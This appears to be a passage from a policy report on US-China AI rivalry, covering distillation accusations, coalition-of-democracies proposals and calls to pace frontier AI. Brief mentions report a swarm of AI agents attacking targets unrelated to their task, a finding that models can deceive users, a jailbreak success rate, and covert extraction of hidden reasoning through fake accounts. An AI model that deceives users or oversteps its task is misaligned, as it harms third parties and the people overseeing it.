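Chinese developers and universities have trained models on American outputs, and some have said so openly. This makes the foreign ministry's references to self-reliance look incomplete. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

The papers give Washington less support on the most serious charge. A team that publishes its method and names the model it used is not hiding much, and 5,000 answers is tiny compared with the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax. The papers show that distillation from American models was ordinary research practice in China, but they do not show who ran the fake accounts.

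Reuters also found that Beijing encourages distillation without telling companies to distill American models. In January 2026, eight Chinese government bodies issued a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports distillation for industrial uses, where small and cheap models are easier to deploy. An official who promotes the technique could easily know that companies use American models for it. That fits the agencies' claim of awareness but falls well short of a state campaign.

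### How far the double standard goes

Covert mass extraction differs from ordinary distillation because it involves deception and lacks the model owner's consent. Developers who distill their own models, or use an open model as its license allows, deceive nobody. The alleged campaigns used thousands of false accounts and prompts designed to recover reasoning that the seller had chosen to hide. If Anthropic's evidence is sound, the ministry's defense of distillation as a neutral technique does not address how the developers obtained the material.

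The American companies have a weaker case when they object in principle to others learning from their work without permission. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI has asked the US government to protect its freedom to train on copyrighted material. A Chinese developer could fairly ask why American companies should be free to train on novels without permission if others may not train on their chatbots' answers.

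This argument is stronger than the one about unnamed American companies distilling Chinese models, but the Commerce Ministry did not make it. The argument makes the companies' complaint look more like a defense of their business than of a general rule, though it does not excuse fake accounts. The authors could at least bring their claim in court, while the Chinese companies face possible sanctions based on evidence they may never see.

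American companies also disagree about this. On July 24, Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to Caixin Global, the letter asked policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorized data collection, and to address the latter with targeted legal and commercial measures. These companies have interests too, since Nvidia sells chips and Meta released an open-weight model in August trained partly through distillation. But their proposal would let the US government punish fraud without treating every capable Chinese model as stolen.

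The developers also have a remedy that doesn't require accusing China. Zhou describes an Anthropic safeguard that stops all users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract reasoning. If the report about Z.AI's delay is accurate, safeguards of this kind were slowing a Chinese competitor while sanctions had only been threatened.

Chinese officials were more flexible in private than in public. At meetings in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that collecting American models' outputs could in some cases be intellectual property theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique but said it was open to acting where the conduct was theft. It made no concrete commitments. A person familiar with the discussions said that in the months before the Reuters report, Chinese developers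 had asked the industry ministry what separates ordinary use of foreign models from organized collection of their outputs.

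## Proposals for a coalition of democracies to stay ahead of China

Export controls, sales bans and measures against distillation can slow Chinese developers, but they don't settle what the United States should do with a lead. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have both proposed that a coalition of democracies use it to write the rules for AI and draw other countries in. Amodei's proposal is detailed enough to show what China would have to give up and would get in return.

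### Altman's two futures

Altman made his case in The Washington Post in July 2024. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) quotes his description of two futures. In one, the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI. In the other, authoritarian governments use it to "cement and expand their power". He wrote that there is "no third option", and pointed to China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and to Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever wins the AI race will rule the world.

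Altman wanted a U.S.-led coalition, and the excerpts in Axios (2024) list four things it had to get right. First, American companies and their government would protect models and training data from theft. Second, they would build many more data centers and power plants. Third, the government would clarify its export controls and decide which chips and data foreign data centers could hold. Fourth, Altman suggested new international bodies for AI, which could resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, or ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses.

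The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* called Altman's worries reasonable but compared his proposals to a wish list for OpenAI. The data centers and government partnerships would certainly have helped the company. An IAEA for AI offers OpenAI no obvious profit, and China could join it. But inspectors need the cooperation of the governments they inspect, and Altman had just presented China's government as one of the threats the coalition should defeat.

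### How the entente would work

In October 2024, Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposed what he called an "entente strategy". He credited the idea to a draft from RAND, an American research organization, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It has five steps:

1. A coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for AI and builds more powerful systems quickly.
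2. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
3. It uses AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick.
4. It offers a share in AI's benefits, the carrot, to any country that supports its strategy for promoting democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.
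5. As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries become isolated. Eventually they do better to "give up competing with democracies", receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy.

Amodei expects AI to cure diseases and speed up economic growth, so a country that stayed outside the coalition might fall behind its neighbors in health and wealth. He hopes democracies could turn their superiority into a durable advantage, and calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union dissolved.

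Transformer summarizes the bargain as authoritarian countries converting to liberal democracy in exchange for AI's economic benefits. Amodei asks only that the rival stop competing. But he also describes how democracies could use superior AI to "win the information war" by giving people in autocracies services that their governments cannot block. He imagines everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. A one-party government that accepted the bargain would therefore have to expect the coalition to help its opponents.

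Anthropic made a shorter version of the argument to diplomats in February 2025, after the AI Action Summit in Paris. It called the summit a missed opportunity and wanted the next one to start from the need for democracies to lead in AI, so that authoritarian countries could not use it for "global military dominance". Four months earlier, Amodei had proposed that democracies use AI to gain military superiority. He believes democracies would use that superiority better, but a government facing it would have to trust that they would.

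The same statement called for governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to support outside evaluators. It also disclosed a finding from Anthropic's own research that AI models can deceive their users. These parts, which don't depend on which country leads, are the most likely to interest a foreign safety official.

### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is the company's fullest account of what a lead would look like. It describes two ways the competition could stand in 2028, by which time Anthropic expects AI to have transformed economies and armed forces.

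| | The United States has a commanding lead | China is neck-and-neck |
|---|---|---|
| American policy | Closes gaps in chip controls, curbs distillation and promotes AI exports | Leaves the gaps open or loosens controls |
| Gap between models | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
| World market | Chinese companies sell only to a narrow group of autocracies | Huawei and Alibaba data centers spread, especially in poorer countries |
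| Security | American cyber defenses improve and the lead deters aggression | Chinese military hackers gain more access to critical systems in most countries |
| Rules for AI | Democracies set them | Authoritarian governments shape them |

Anthropic warns in its introduction that China might overtake America, but in the second scenario Chinese models are still a few months behind in 2028. That is roughly the gap Anthropic saw in May 2026, when it estimated the American lead at "at least several months". The scenario differs from 2026 in how widely China uses its models and how much AI can do. Anthropic describes no future in which the two countries are nearly level and agree on limits, so its readers face much the same choice as Altman's.

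Most of the evidence concerns computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study estimated that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions.

These figures support the claim that China depends on foreign chips, but they don't establish a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic doesn't show how it gets from a ratio of chips to a number of months, and by its own account Chinese companies had stayed within months of the frontier despite the shortage. It attributes this to smuggling, rented data centers and distillation, and argues that the gap would widen if Washington stopped all three. The gap might widen, but any estimate of how much is a guess.

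Anthropic writes that its concern is with the Chinese Communist Party, that it does not seek to undermine the interests of the Chinese people, and that it respects Chinese AI researchers and hopes for peaceful relations. This distinction is sincere enough to shape the wording throughout, but it has much less effect on the policies, which would deny chips and models to Chinese companies and, in the better scenario, push them out of most foreign markets. Engineers at those companies would bear much of the harm. The officials who would have to be reassured belong to the Party that Anthropic says it opposes.

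The company also supports safety talks with Chinese experts. It argues that their prospects are best when the United States "maintains a large capabilities advantage", because a lead gives Americans more influence over safety in China. A large lead would give American negotiators more to bargain with, but it would also give Chinese officials more reason to suspect that any agreed limit was meant to keep China in second place, a worry that Shoker and colleagues raised about confidence-building measures in 2023. By September 2026 the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, although nobody had shown that America was a year or two ahead.

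Anthropic published the paper on May 14, 2026, during President Trump's visit to China. Zhang (2026) had predicted that chips and AI models would be among the most consequential subjects the two leaders bargained over. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* described the timing as no coincidence, but it also noted that Congress was debating chip controls and cloud access that month, which was reason enough to publish then. Anthropic did not mention the visit. Whatever Anthropic intended, Chinese officials hosting Trump could read a leading American developer urging Washington to "lock in" an advantage over China.

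To show how much its Mythos Preview model had changed the competition, Anthropic quoted a Chinese cybersecurity analyst, which would have stood out to a Chinese reader. The analyst compared the model to a rival's "fully automatic Gatling gun" and said China was still sharpening swords. Anthropic used the remark to argue for urgency in Washington, whereas a company trying to reassure China would have tried to address the fear it expressed.

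### The coalition as Amodei described it in June 2026

A month later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a broader role for the coalition. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate safety rules, speed up one another's access to AI's benefits, defend each other with AI-powered drones and cyber defenses, and cooperate on unemployment. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties.

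Amodei also described higher stakes than before, writing that a country even three years behind in AI might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The comparison makes the case for a lead vivid to Americans, but to people in the country that is supposed to fall behind, it describes the danger that Patell and Guest worried could push a government towards preventive war.

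In some ways this version is more open than the entente. Countries that are not natural allies could join if they met the coalition's standards, and Amodei hopes the whole world eventually will. Each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs". If some countries refused, the coalition would be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" those that remained committed to repression. China is not formally excluded, but its government would have to change how it rules to qualify.

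### How the offer looks from Beijing

The plan depends on China's government deciding that it would do better inside the coalition than outside it. It would first have to give up competing, or at least fall far behind, and then trust the coalition to deliver the benefits.

Suppose, using arbitrary scores, that a government rates joining the coalition at 7 if the coalition keeps its promises and 0 if it breaks them, and rates continuing to compete at 4. If *q* is the probability that the coalition keeps its promises, joining has an expected score of 7*q*, so it is the better choice only when *q* exceeds 57%. If the coalition grows strong enough to cut the score for competing to 2, joining is better once *q* exceeds 29%, which is how the stick is meant to work. But that strength also makes the promises harder to believe, because a coalition that powerful would lose little by breaking them.

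Amodei could reduce this problem by describing guarantees that China could enforce, such as a share in running the supply chain or a treaty that would be hard to leave, but his texts contain none. Because every member would keep full authority over its own affairs, the coalition could not stop a later American president from cutting China off again. The promise looks even weaker because Anthropic already refuses to sell Claude to Chinese-owned companies for any purpose, including medicine.

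Chinese leaders would presumably think poorly of any bargain that removed their party from power, even if it greatly improved the country's hospitals. "Eternal 1991" may sound like peace to an American reader, but 1991 was also the year the Soviet Communist Party lost power.

They also have reason to see the plan as more than one executive's opinion. Transformer, citing Wired, credits a small group of officials with much of the work on the Biden administration's chip controls. The group included Tarun Chhabra, now Anthropic's head of national security, and Jason Matheny, whom Amodei thanks for comments on the June 2026 essay. The Trump administration has been much less consistent. Its AI adviser David Sacks wanted the world, including China, to run on American technology, which is hard to reconcile with denying China chips.

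Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* predicts that as Washington takes stronger measures of this kind to slow Chinese AI, a "cornered China" would look for ways to push back, possibly including in the Taiwan Strait. The US softened its position on chips after China restricted rare earth exports, which suggests that China has such options. Amodei's last step works only if China runs out of them before the confrontation becomes dangerous.

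In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Jordan Ryan (2026) praises Amodei for asking for binding regulation but argues that AI's worst risks do not stop at the coalition's borders, a practical objection that applies even if China never responds. An engineered pathogen would kill people both inside and outside the coalition. Checking whether anyone is taking such risks requires access to the places where they arise, and a closed coalition has access mainly to friendly countries. Ryan points out that the nuclear age produced both alliances and the Non-Proliferation Treaty and IAEA inspections, which governments designed for rivals as well as allies.

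Ryan acknowledges that verification is difficult. Negotiators spent a decade on inspections for biological weapons before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. He concludes that governments should start work early on verification methods for AI, beginning with a process at the United Nations. A coalition could still be useful in the meantime, and democracies can coordinate their own safety tests without waiting for China. Ryan's argument undermines the sequence in Amodei's plan, in which democracies cooperate with adversaries after those adversaries have lost.

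### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, rejects the premise of these proposals. In a 2025 paper he argued that the story of an American-Chinese race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a passage that gives the reasoning. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but the strong version of the story comes almost entirely from the West, often from people who stand to gain from it. In this account, the race that does exist is mostly among American companies.

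Transformer's article, which draws on later work with Ó hÉigeartaigh, presents the evidence about China:

- AI+, the government's main plan for the technology, is about spreading AI through industry and does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks.
- The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI.
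- The state has not gathered the country's computing power into a single project, as a serious government attempt to build AGI would require.
- Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

This is good evidence against a Chinese government crash program, but weaker evidence against competition. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Chinese companies have rented chips abroad and allegedly run thousands of fake accounts to stay near the frontier. A government can also want AI mainly for factories and still refuse to fall two years behind, particularly after reading what Americans expect to do with such a lead.

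Some critics object to describing even real competition as a race. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* disputes that there is a single finish line and a single victor. Anthropic agrees on that point, and wrote in the 2028 paper that "race" gives a false impression because the contest will be continuous. But a contest without an end is not obviously more reassuring, since the weaker side can never expect the pressure to stop.

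Others focus on who benefits. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race story "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it earns them government patronage. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, found that critics also accuse the story's promoters of exaggerating China's abilities. But the review found that the story rests largely on officials and commentators treating AI as a matter of national security, so companies could profit from the fear without having to invent it. According to Axios reporters, Biden's advisers said privately that every move was meant to keep China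 from getting ahead.

The most important criticism for reassurance is that the story could make itself true. In the summer of 2025, Washington released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that soon afterward, at a meeting during the World AI Conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one unnamed person's remark about a government document, but it describes a specific way American rhetoric could do harm, which is by weakening the Chinese officials and scientists most likely to respond to a safety disclosure. A company that uses similar language about dominance would add to the problem.

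### The case that authoritarian leadership would be worse

Amodei and Anthropic have an answer to these critics that does not depend on China racing for AGI. They argue that dictators have always needed many people to watch, arrest and punish others, and that those people can refuse, but AI could do much of that work instead. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and mass collection of biometric data, and to the Chinese military's purchases of DeepSeek models. If a government like that had been the first to build a model as capable as Mythos Preview, it would have been the first able to use such a model to find and exploit software flaws.

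Repression in Xinjiang is well documented, and a permanent, automated version of it would be a catastrophe for the people living under it. That danger justifies refusing to sell surveillance tools and hardening Western networks. It is a weaker reason to seek military superiority, which would not by itself free anyone in Xinjiang. Amodei hopes that AI controlled by democracies would eventually weaken repressive governments. This prospect gives the plan its moral appeal, but it is also why the plan fails to reassure Beijing.

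He also wants democracies to restrain themselves. According to The Decoder, his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* argues that they should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. In June 2026 he proposed banning fully autonomous weapons at home and closing the loophole that lets agencies buy Americans' personal data in bulk. Like the limits he had set for the Pentagon, these measures would mostly protect Americans.

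Current Affairs criticizes the division of countries into good democracies and bad autocracies, and objects to strengthening the American military while it is led by a president the magazine regards as an aggressor. Amodei's argument has a problem even if the magazine is wrong about the president, because the argument relies on what democracies are generally like, while other governments have to deal with the particular administration in Washington.

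*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the United States might lose the race and that humanity might lose control of AI altogether. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, had already attacked the entente on national security grounds in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calling it "fundamentally flawed" whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. If building such systems quickly is likely to end in loss of control, it hardly matters which side builds them first.

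Anthropic replies with the argument Amodei had made to ChinaTalk, that a long lead leaves time for safety work. The 2028 paper adds that governments in a close race may hesitate to regulate. It also reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results, and that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. These findings are fair reasons to worry about Chinese safeguards.

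But if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that American companies are mainly racing one another, a lead over China would not slow them down. OpenAI could be two years ahead of DeepSeek and still only weeks ahead of Google. The mandatory testing that Amodei proposes would slow them more, because every American developer would have to wait for the results. Congress may find it easier to pass such a law while China is far behind, as Anthropic suggests, but the law would work without the coalition.

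## Calling for a joint slowdown and a wider American lead at once

Amodei had long wanted democracies to stay well ahead of China in AI. On September 12, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he also argued for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI development so that safety work and institutions can keep up. He accepted that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation, and in the same essay he asked Washington to keep advanced chips out of China.

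### The three steps

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI systems had begun helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he thought had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI platform Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

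He did not want companies to stop training models. He wanted them to take enough time to make each model safe, and he wanted outsiders to confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
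2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, and take seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without asking China for anything. The outside evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and most of the access that internal risk teams have, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. This step would help foreign readers more than anything else in the plan, because outsiders have had no good way to check a system card. A Chinese official might distrust an American evaluator too, but someone who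 can inspect the company's training and report its incidents is a more credible source than the company itself.

### The lead as a limit on slowing down

The rest of the plan depends much more on China. Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead their rivals in authoritarian countries, because projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead if they slowed more. He therefore wanted the US government to keep restricting chips and chipmaking equipment, act against smuggling and remote access to data centers, and protect American models from theft and distillation.

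He also described agreements the United States might eventually reach with China. The Indian Express reports that he would start with narrow ones, such as a ban on AI assistance with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A more ambitious agreement could set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He thought a full global pause was unlikely because it would be extremely difficult to verify.

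Put as a series of steps, his argument for restricting China and negotiating with it is:

1. AI is improving faster than companies can learn to make it safe. An extra year or two of safety work would greatly reduce the danger.
2. A Chinese lead would be very dangerous. Chinese developers would run risks that American companies are carefully preventing, and even if nothing went wrong, China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily.
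3. If only the democracies slow down, Chinese developers will keep going.
4. The democracies can therefore slow down by no more than their lead.
5. Chip controls and measures against copying widen the lead, so they allow a longer slowdown.
6. A worldwide slowdown needs China's agreement, and a wider lead creates more room to negotiate one.

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports an objection from Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, that Amodei accepts the need for cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. This describes Amodei's essay accurately, but the two aims are logically consistent. The United States restricted trade with the Soviet Union for decades and still signed arms control treaties with it. Whether the aims help each other in practice depends mostly on steps 3 and 6.

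Step 3 treats Chinese progress as independent of American progress, which it probably isn't. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American companies so closely. Besides distilling American models, they adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proven and read about promising techniques.

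A follower of this kind loses some of its advantage when the leader slows down. Suppose Chinese developers gain six months of progress by following. If American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months of testing, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap may hardly change. According to the article, limits on computing power or automated research will use up part of the American lead, though probably not all of it.

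These are rough estimates, and ChinaTalk acknowledges that nobody knows exactly what pacing would look like. But Anthropic's own account of distillation supports them, because Anthropic attributed Chinese developers' rapid progress partly to American models. A reader who believes that has less reason to fear that a modest American slowdown would let China take the lead.

### How large a lead would be enough

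Amodei's argument implies a minimum lead. Suppose American companies are seven months ahead and drop to half speed while Chinese companies stay at full speed. The Chinese companies gain half a month of progress every month, so they catch up after 14 months. By then, the American companies have spent 14 months on work that would normally have taken seven. The slowdown has given them seven extra months, the same as their original lead.

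Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. If Chinese companies did continue at full speed, the United States would have to start 12 to 24 months ahead and would have no lead left at the end. Anthropic's 2028 paper, published four months earlier, gives the same range. Anthropic called a lead of that size "enormously advantageous", but that does not mean it would be enough.

In September, Amodei wrote that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible". Anthropic had already made this request in December 2025, nine months before its chief executive called for a slowdown, when Chhabra asked the Senate for "as large of a lead as possible" in testimony about keeping American developers dominant. Amodei had said since early 2025, however, that a lead would leave time for safety work.

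Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at GovAI, has made the fullest criticism of this open-ended goal. When she visited Washington, several people told her that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would put the United States further ahead and so make it more comfortable with pacing. She asked how large a lead would be enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. From the range of policies meant to slow China, she inferred that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

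Qian thinks the problem is largely psychological. Evaluations over the previous year had consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet Americans went on describing China as catching up. When the models did not support the claim, people pointed to other supposed advantages:

- **Talent.** Some prominent researchers have returned to China. But of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
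- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, the advantage behind OpenAI's warning of an "electron gap". Qian replies that power cannot make up for the advanced chips China lacks.
- **Data.** Chinese surveillance produces a great deal of raw data, but developers increasingly improve their models with specialized training data, and China's industry for producing it is at a very early stage.

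If Americans will feel able to slow down only when they are less afraid, a wider measured lead may never be enough. Qian warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. Companies make this more likely when they tell Congress that China is about to catch up, even if they also say they want to slow down.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what the lead is supposed to be in. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But a country can be ahead in mathematics and behind in robotics or factories, and a benchmark lead can disappear with the next release. He would rather ask whether one side can do something specific to the other, such as carry out a cyberattack that the victim cannot detect or recover from.

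Amodei has a reasonable excuse for not saying how large a lead the United States needs. That depends on how long safety work will take, which nobody knows, and on a gap that is hard to measure. A defender could add that more time is useful even without a target, since each month allows more testing. But Amodei could have named a condition for slowing down. American companies might, for example, promise to start once independent testers found Chinese models at least a year behind. A Chinese reader could then check whether they kept the promise. Without such a condition, American companies can respond to a wider lead either by slowing down or by asking for a still wider one.

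### Whether a wider lead would bring China to an agreement

Amodei expects a lead to help with negotiations as well as provide time. According to The Indian Express, he argued that if the United States extended its lead over the next three to five years, it and China might find it easier to bargain over limits. China would have more to gain from an agreement if it were falling behind, and the United States would have more to offer.

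The timing is a problem for this argument. Amodei feared that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. If the stronger bargaining position takes three to five years to build, China's agreement would come long after the danger he describes.

He also compared the problem to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union, as Falcucci mentions in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*. Those talks opened in 1969, when the Soviet Union had nearly matched the American force of long-range missiles. Moscow had rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. This history gives little support to the idea that a rival becomes more willing to accept limits as it falls further behind. An advantage can still help in negotiations,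 and American progress on missile defenses probably gave Soviet leaders a reason to talk.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to secure a mutual one. This is a better argument for controls than the one about breathing room, but a threat works only if the other side can avoid the penalty by agreeing. The agreements that The Indian Express describes in Amodei's essay include no easing of chip controls. If the controls would continue whatever China did, they would give Beijing no reason to sign.

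Salib's point also makes it harder to persuade Beijing to accept Amodei's speed limit. If China is seven months behind and both countries advance at the same limited rate, China stays seven months behind for as long as the agreement lasts. If both countries instead agreed to a ceiling, and built no models above a certain level of capability until they could show that such models were safe, the American companies would reach the ceiling first and wait there, and the Chinese companies could catch up. Beijing would have much more reason to accept a ceiling than a speed limit, but Amodei would presumably find a ceiling harder to accept, because the United States would lose the lead he wants to keep.

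Bauschard worries that a large American lead might not produce talks. Citing a 2025 report by FP Analytics, he suggests that Beijing could instead act against Taiwan or American AI companies before the lead became durable.

### The Foreign Ministry's reply

On September 14, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question about the essay at a regular press conference. He said all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

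The complaint about fearmongering was clearly aimed at Amodei, who had written that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" and cited Treasury Secretary Bessent in agreement. In the remarks that the Associated Press reported, Guo responded to the way Amodei described China, but he did not say that China would refuse to slow down, and he did not comment on the embedded evaluators or the proposed ban on help with biological weapons.

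Stan reports that China's Commerce Ministry responded more harshly, calling the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". But the Associated Press connects that ministry's complaints with the American accusations of distillation, which came out a few days before the essay. The Foreign Ministry's reply is therefore safer evidence of what the government said about Amodei.

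Chinese government spokesmen rarely respond to an American executive's essay as well as to American policy. Guo's response shows that officials were willing to answer company rhetoric in public, but not that the essay destroyed any trust. Guo gave no sign that Anthropic had reassured him before, and the two governments still agreed to an AI dialogue later that month.

Other evidence suggests that Beijing objected more to the terms than to the subject. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for a faster start on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, argues that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem (Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society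 Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing's practical question is what cooperation would consist of if the United States wants China's help on frontier safety while restricting its access to computing power.

Amodei's language about China may have been meant for Washington. An American president is unlikely to support a slowdown that seems to help China, and Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in the capital you can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. But Amodei's argument hurt him in Beijing and did not persuade the White House, at least at first. The day after the essay appeared, President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and played down calls for his administration to slow AI development.

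### Calls that did not mention a lead

Earlier, in July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a different kind of appeal, a public letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to back an "international effort" to "deliberately pace" AI. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want America to Outsource Its Sovereignty*, a hostile commentary.

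The Dossier criticizes the letter for not acknowledging that the United States and China are the only two countries at the frontier. A Chinese official would probably count that in the letter's favor, since it calls for an international effort without describing any country as the danger. But the omission exposed the signatories to the charge of proposing "unilateral technological disarmament". The Dossier also asks how anyone could verify a slowdown in China, since AI development emits no gases that satellites could detect. That objection is fair and applies equally to Amodei's third step.

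The Anthropic Institute, part of Amodei's company, had called in June for an option to pause AI development. An option is easier to agree on than a slowdown because it commits nobody to stop on a particular date. American and Chinese experts could work on how to verify a pause without first agreeing which country would be ahead when it began. But a month earlier Anthropic had urged Washington to lock in a long lead, so a Chinese reader could suspect that the company wanted the option only once that lead was secure.

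OpenAI has also asked for cooperation with China and for American victory, though usually on different occasions. In June 2023 Altman told a Beijing conference by video link that he hoped Chinese researchers would help make advanced AI safe. A year later, in one article, he both proposed an international body for AI and presented authoritarian governments as the enemy. In March 2025 the company told the White House that American AI should prevail over the Chinese Communist Party's. When Amodei's essay came out in September 2026, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier".

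A Chinese reader who saw only the Beijing speech would have found OpenAI more welcoming than Anthropic ever was. But all these statements are public, and anyone who read them together would have trouble telling which one described OpenAI's policy. Amodei is less welcoming but easier to understand, because he states his conditions for cooperating and the restrictions he wants in the meantime.

### Wordings that leave room for a yes

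Some of these proposals would be much easier than others for a Chinese official to accept in public.

| Wording | What Beijing would have to accept |
|---|---|
| A lead "as large as possible" (Amodei) | That it should stay behind, with no stated limit |
| A Chinese lead is a "grave danger" (Amodei) | That its own success is the threat |
| A speed limit on recursive self-improvement (Amodei) | The same rule for both countries, but also the existing gap |
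| An "international effort" to pace AI (employees' letter) | A slowdown, without being named as the danger |
| A ban on AI help with biological weapons (Amodei) | A limit that costs neither country its position |

The ban on help with biological weapons has the best chance of being agreed. It serves both governments' interests whichever country is ahead, and neither has to call the other an adversary to sign it. Amodei could have proposed it without mentioning an American lead.

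China has agreed to wording of this kind before. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi publicly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both made the same commitment, and neither had to mention who was ahead in AI.

Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, tried to apply the same principle to a whole agenda. *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which he drafted with an AI model, starts from risks that both countries face and neither can fully guard against alone. The agenda includes nuclear command and control, biological catastrophe and notification of AI incidents. Neither country would have to give up legitimate security, economic or technological interests, so Washington could presumably keep its chip controls and Beijing could still object to them.

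Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser writing to The Straits Times, also recommends starting from shared vulnerability. He cites research finding that describing an adversary negatively makes the public more resistant to cooperating with it against a common threat. The research studied the public, not national leaders, but Amodei's second step depends on support in democracies as well, so his language about China could make even that step harder. Falcucci accepts that Amodei's arguments for export controls may be sound, but objects to leading with them when proposing a partnership.

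Softer wording would give the officials in Beijing who want an agreement something they could defend at home. It would not remove the controls, though, and Chinese officials would still judge the United States mainly by its actions. Bishop is skeptical that the politics will allow even the talks he proposes.

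## American arms makers and Soviet perceptions in the Cold War

Outsiders can't know what Chinese officials privately think of American AI companies, but the Cold War left better records. Declassified estimates show how many bombers and missiles Washington expected the Soviet Union to build, and later intelligence shows how many it built. Soviet specialists also published their views on what drove American policy, including the arms industry's stake in it.

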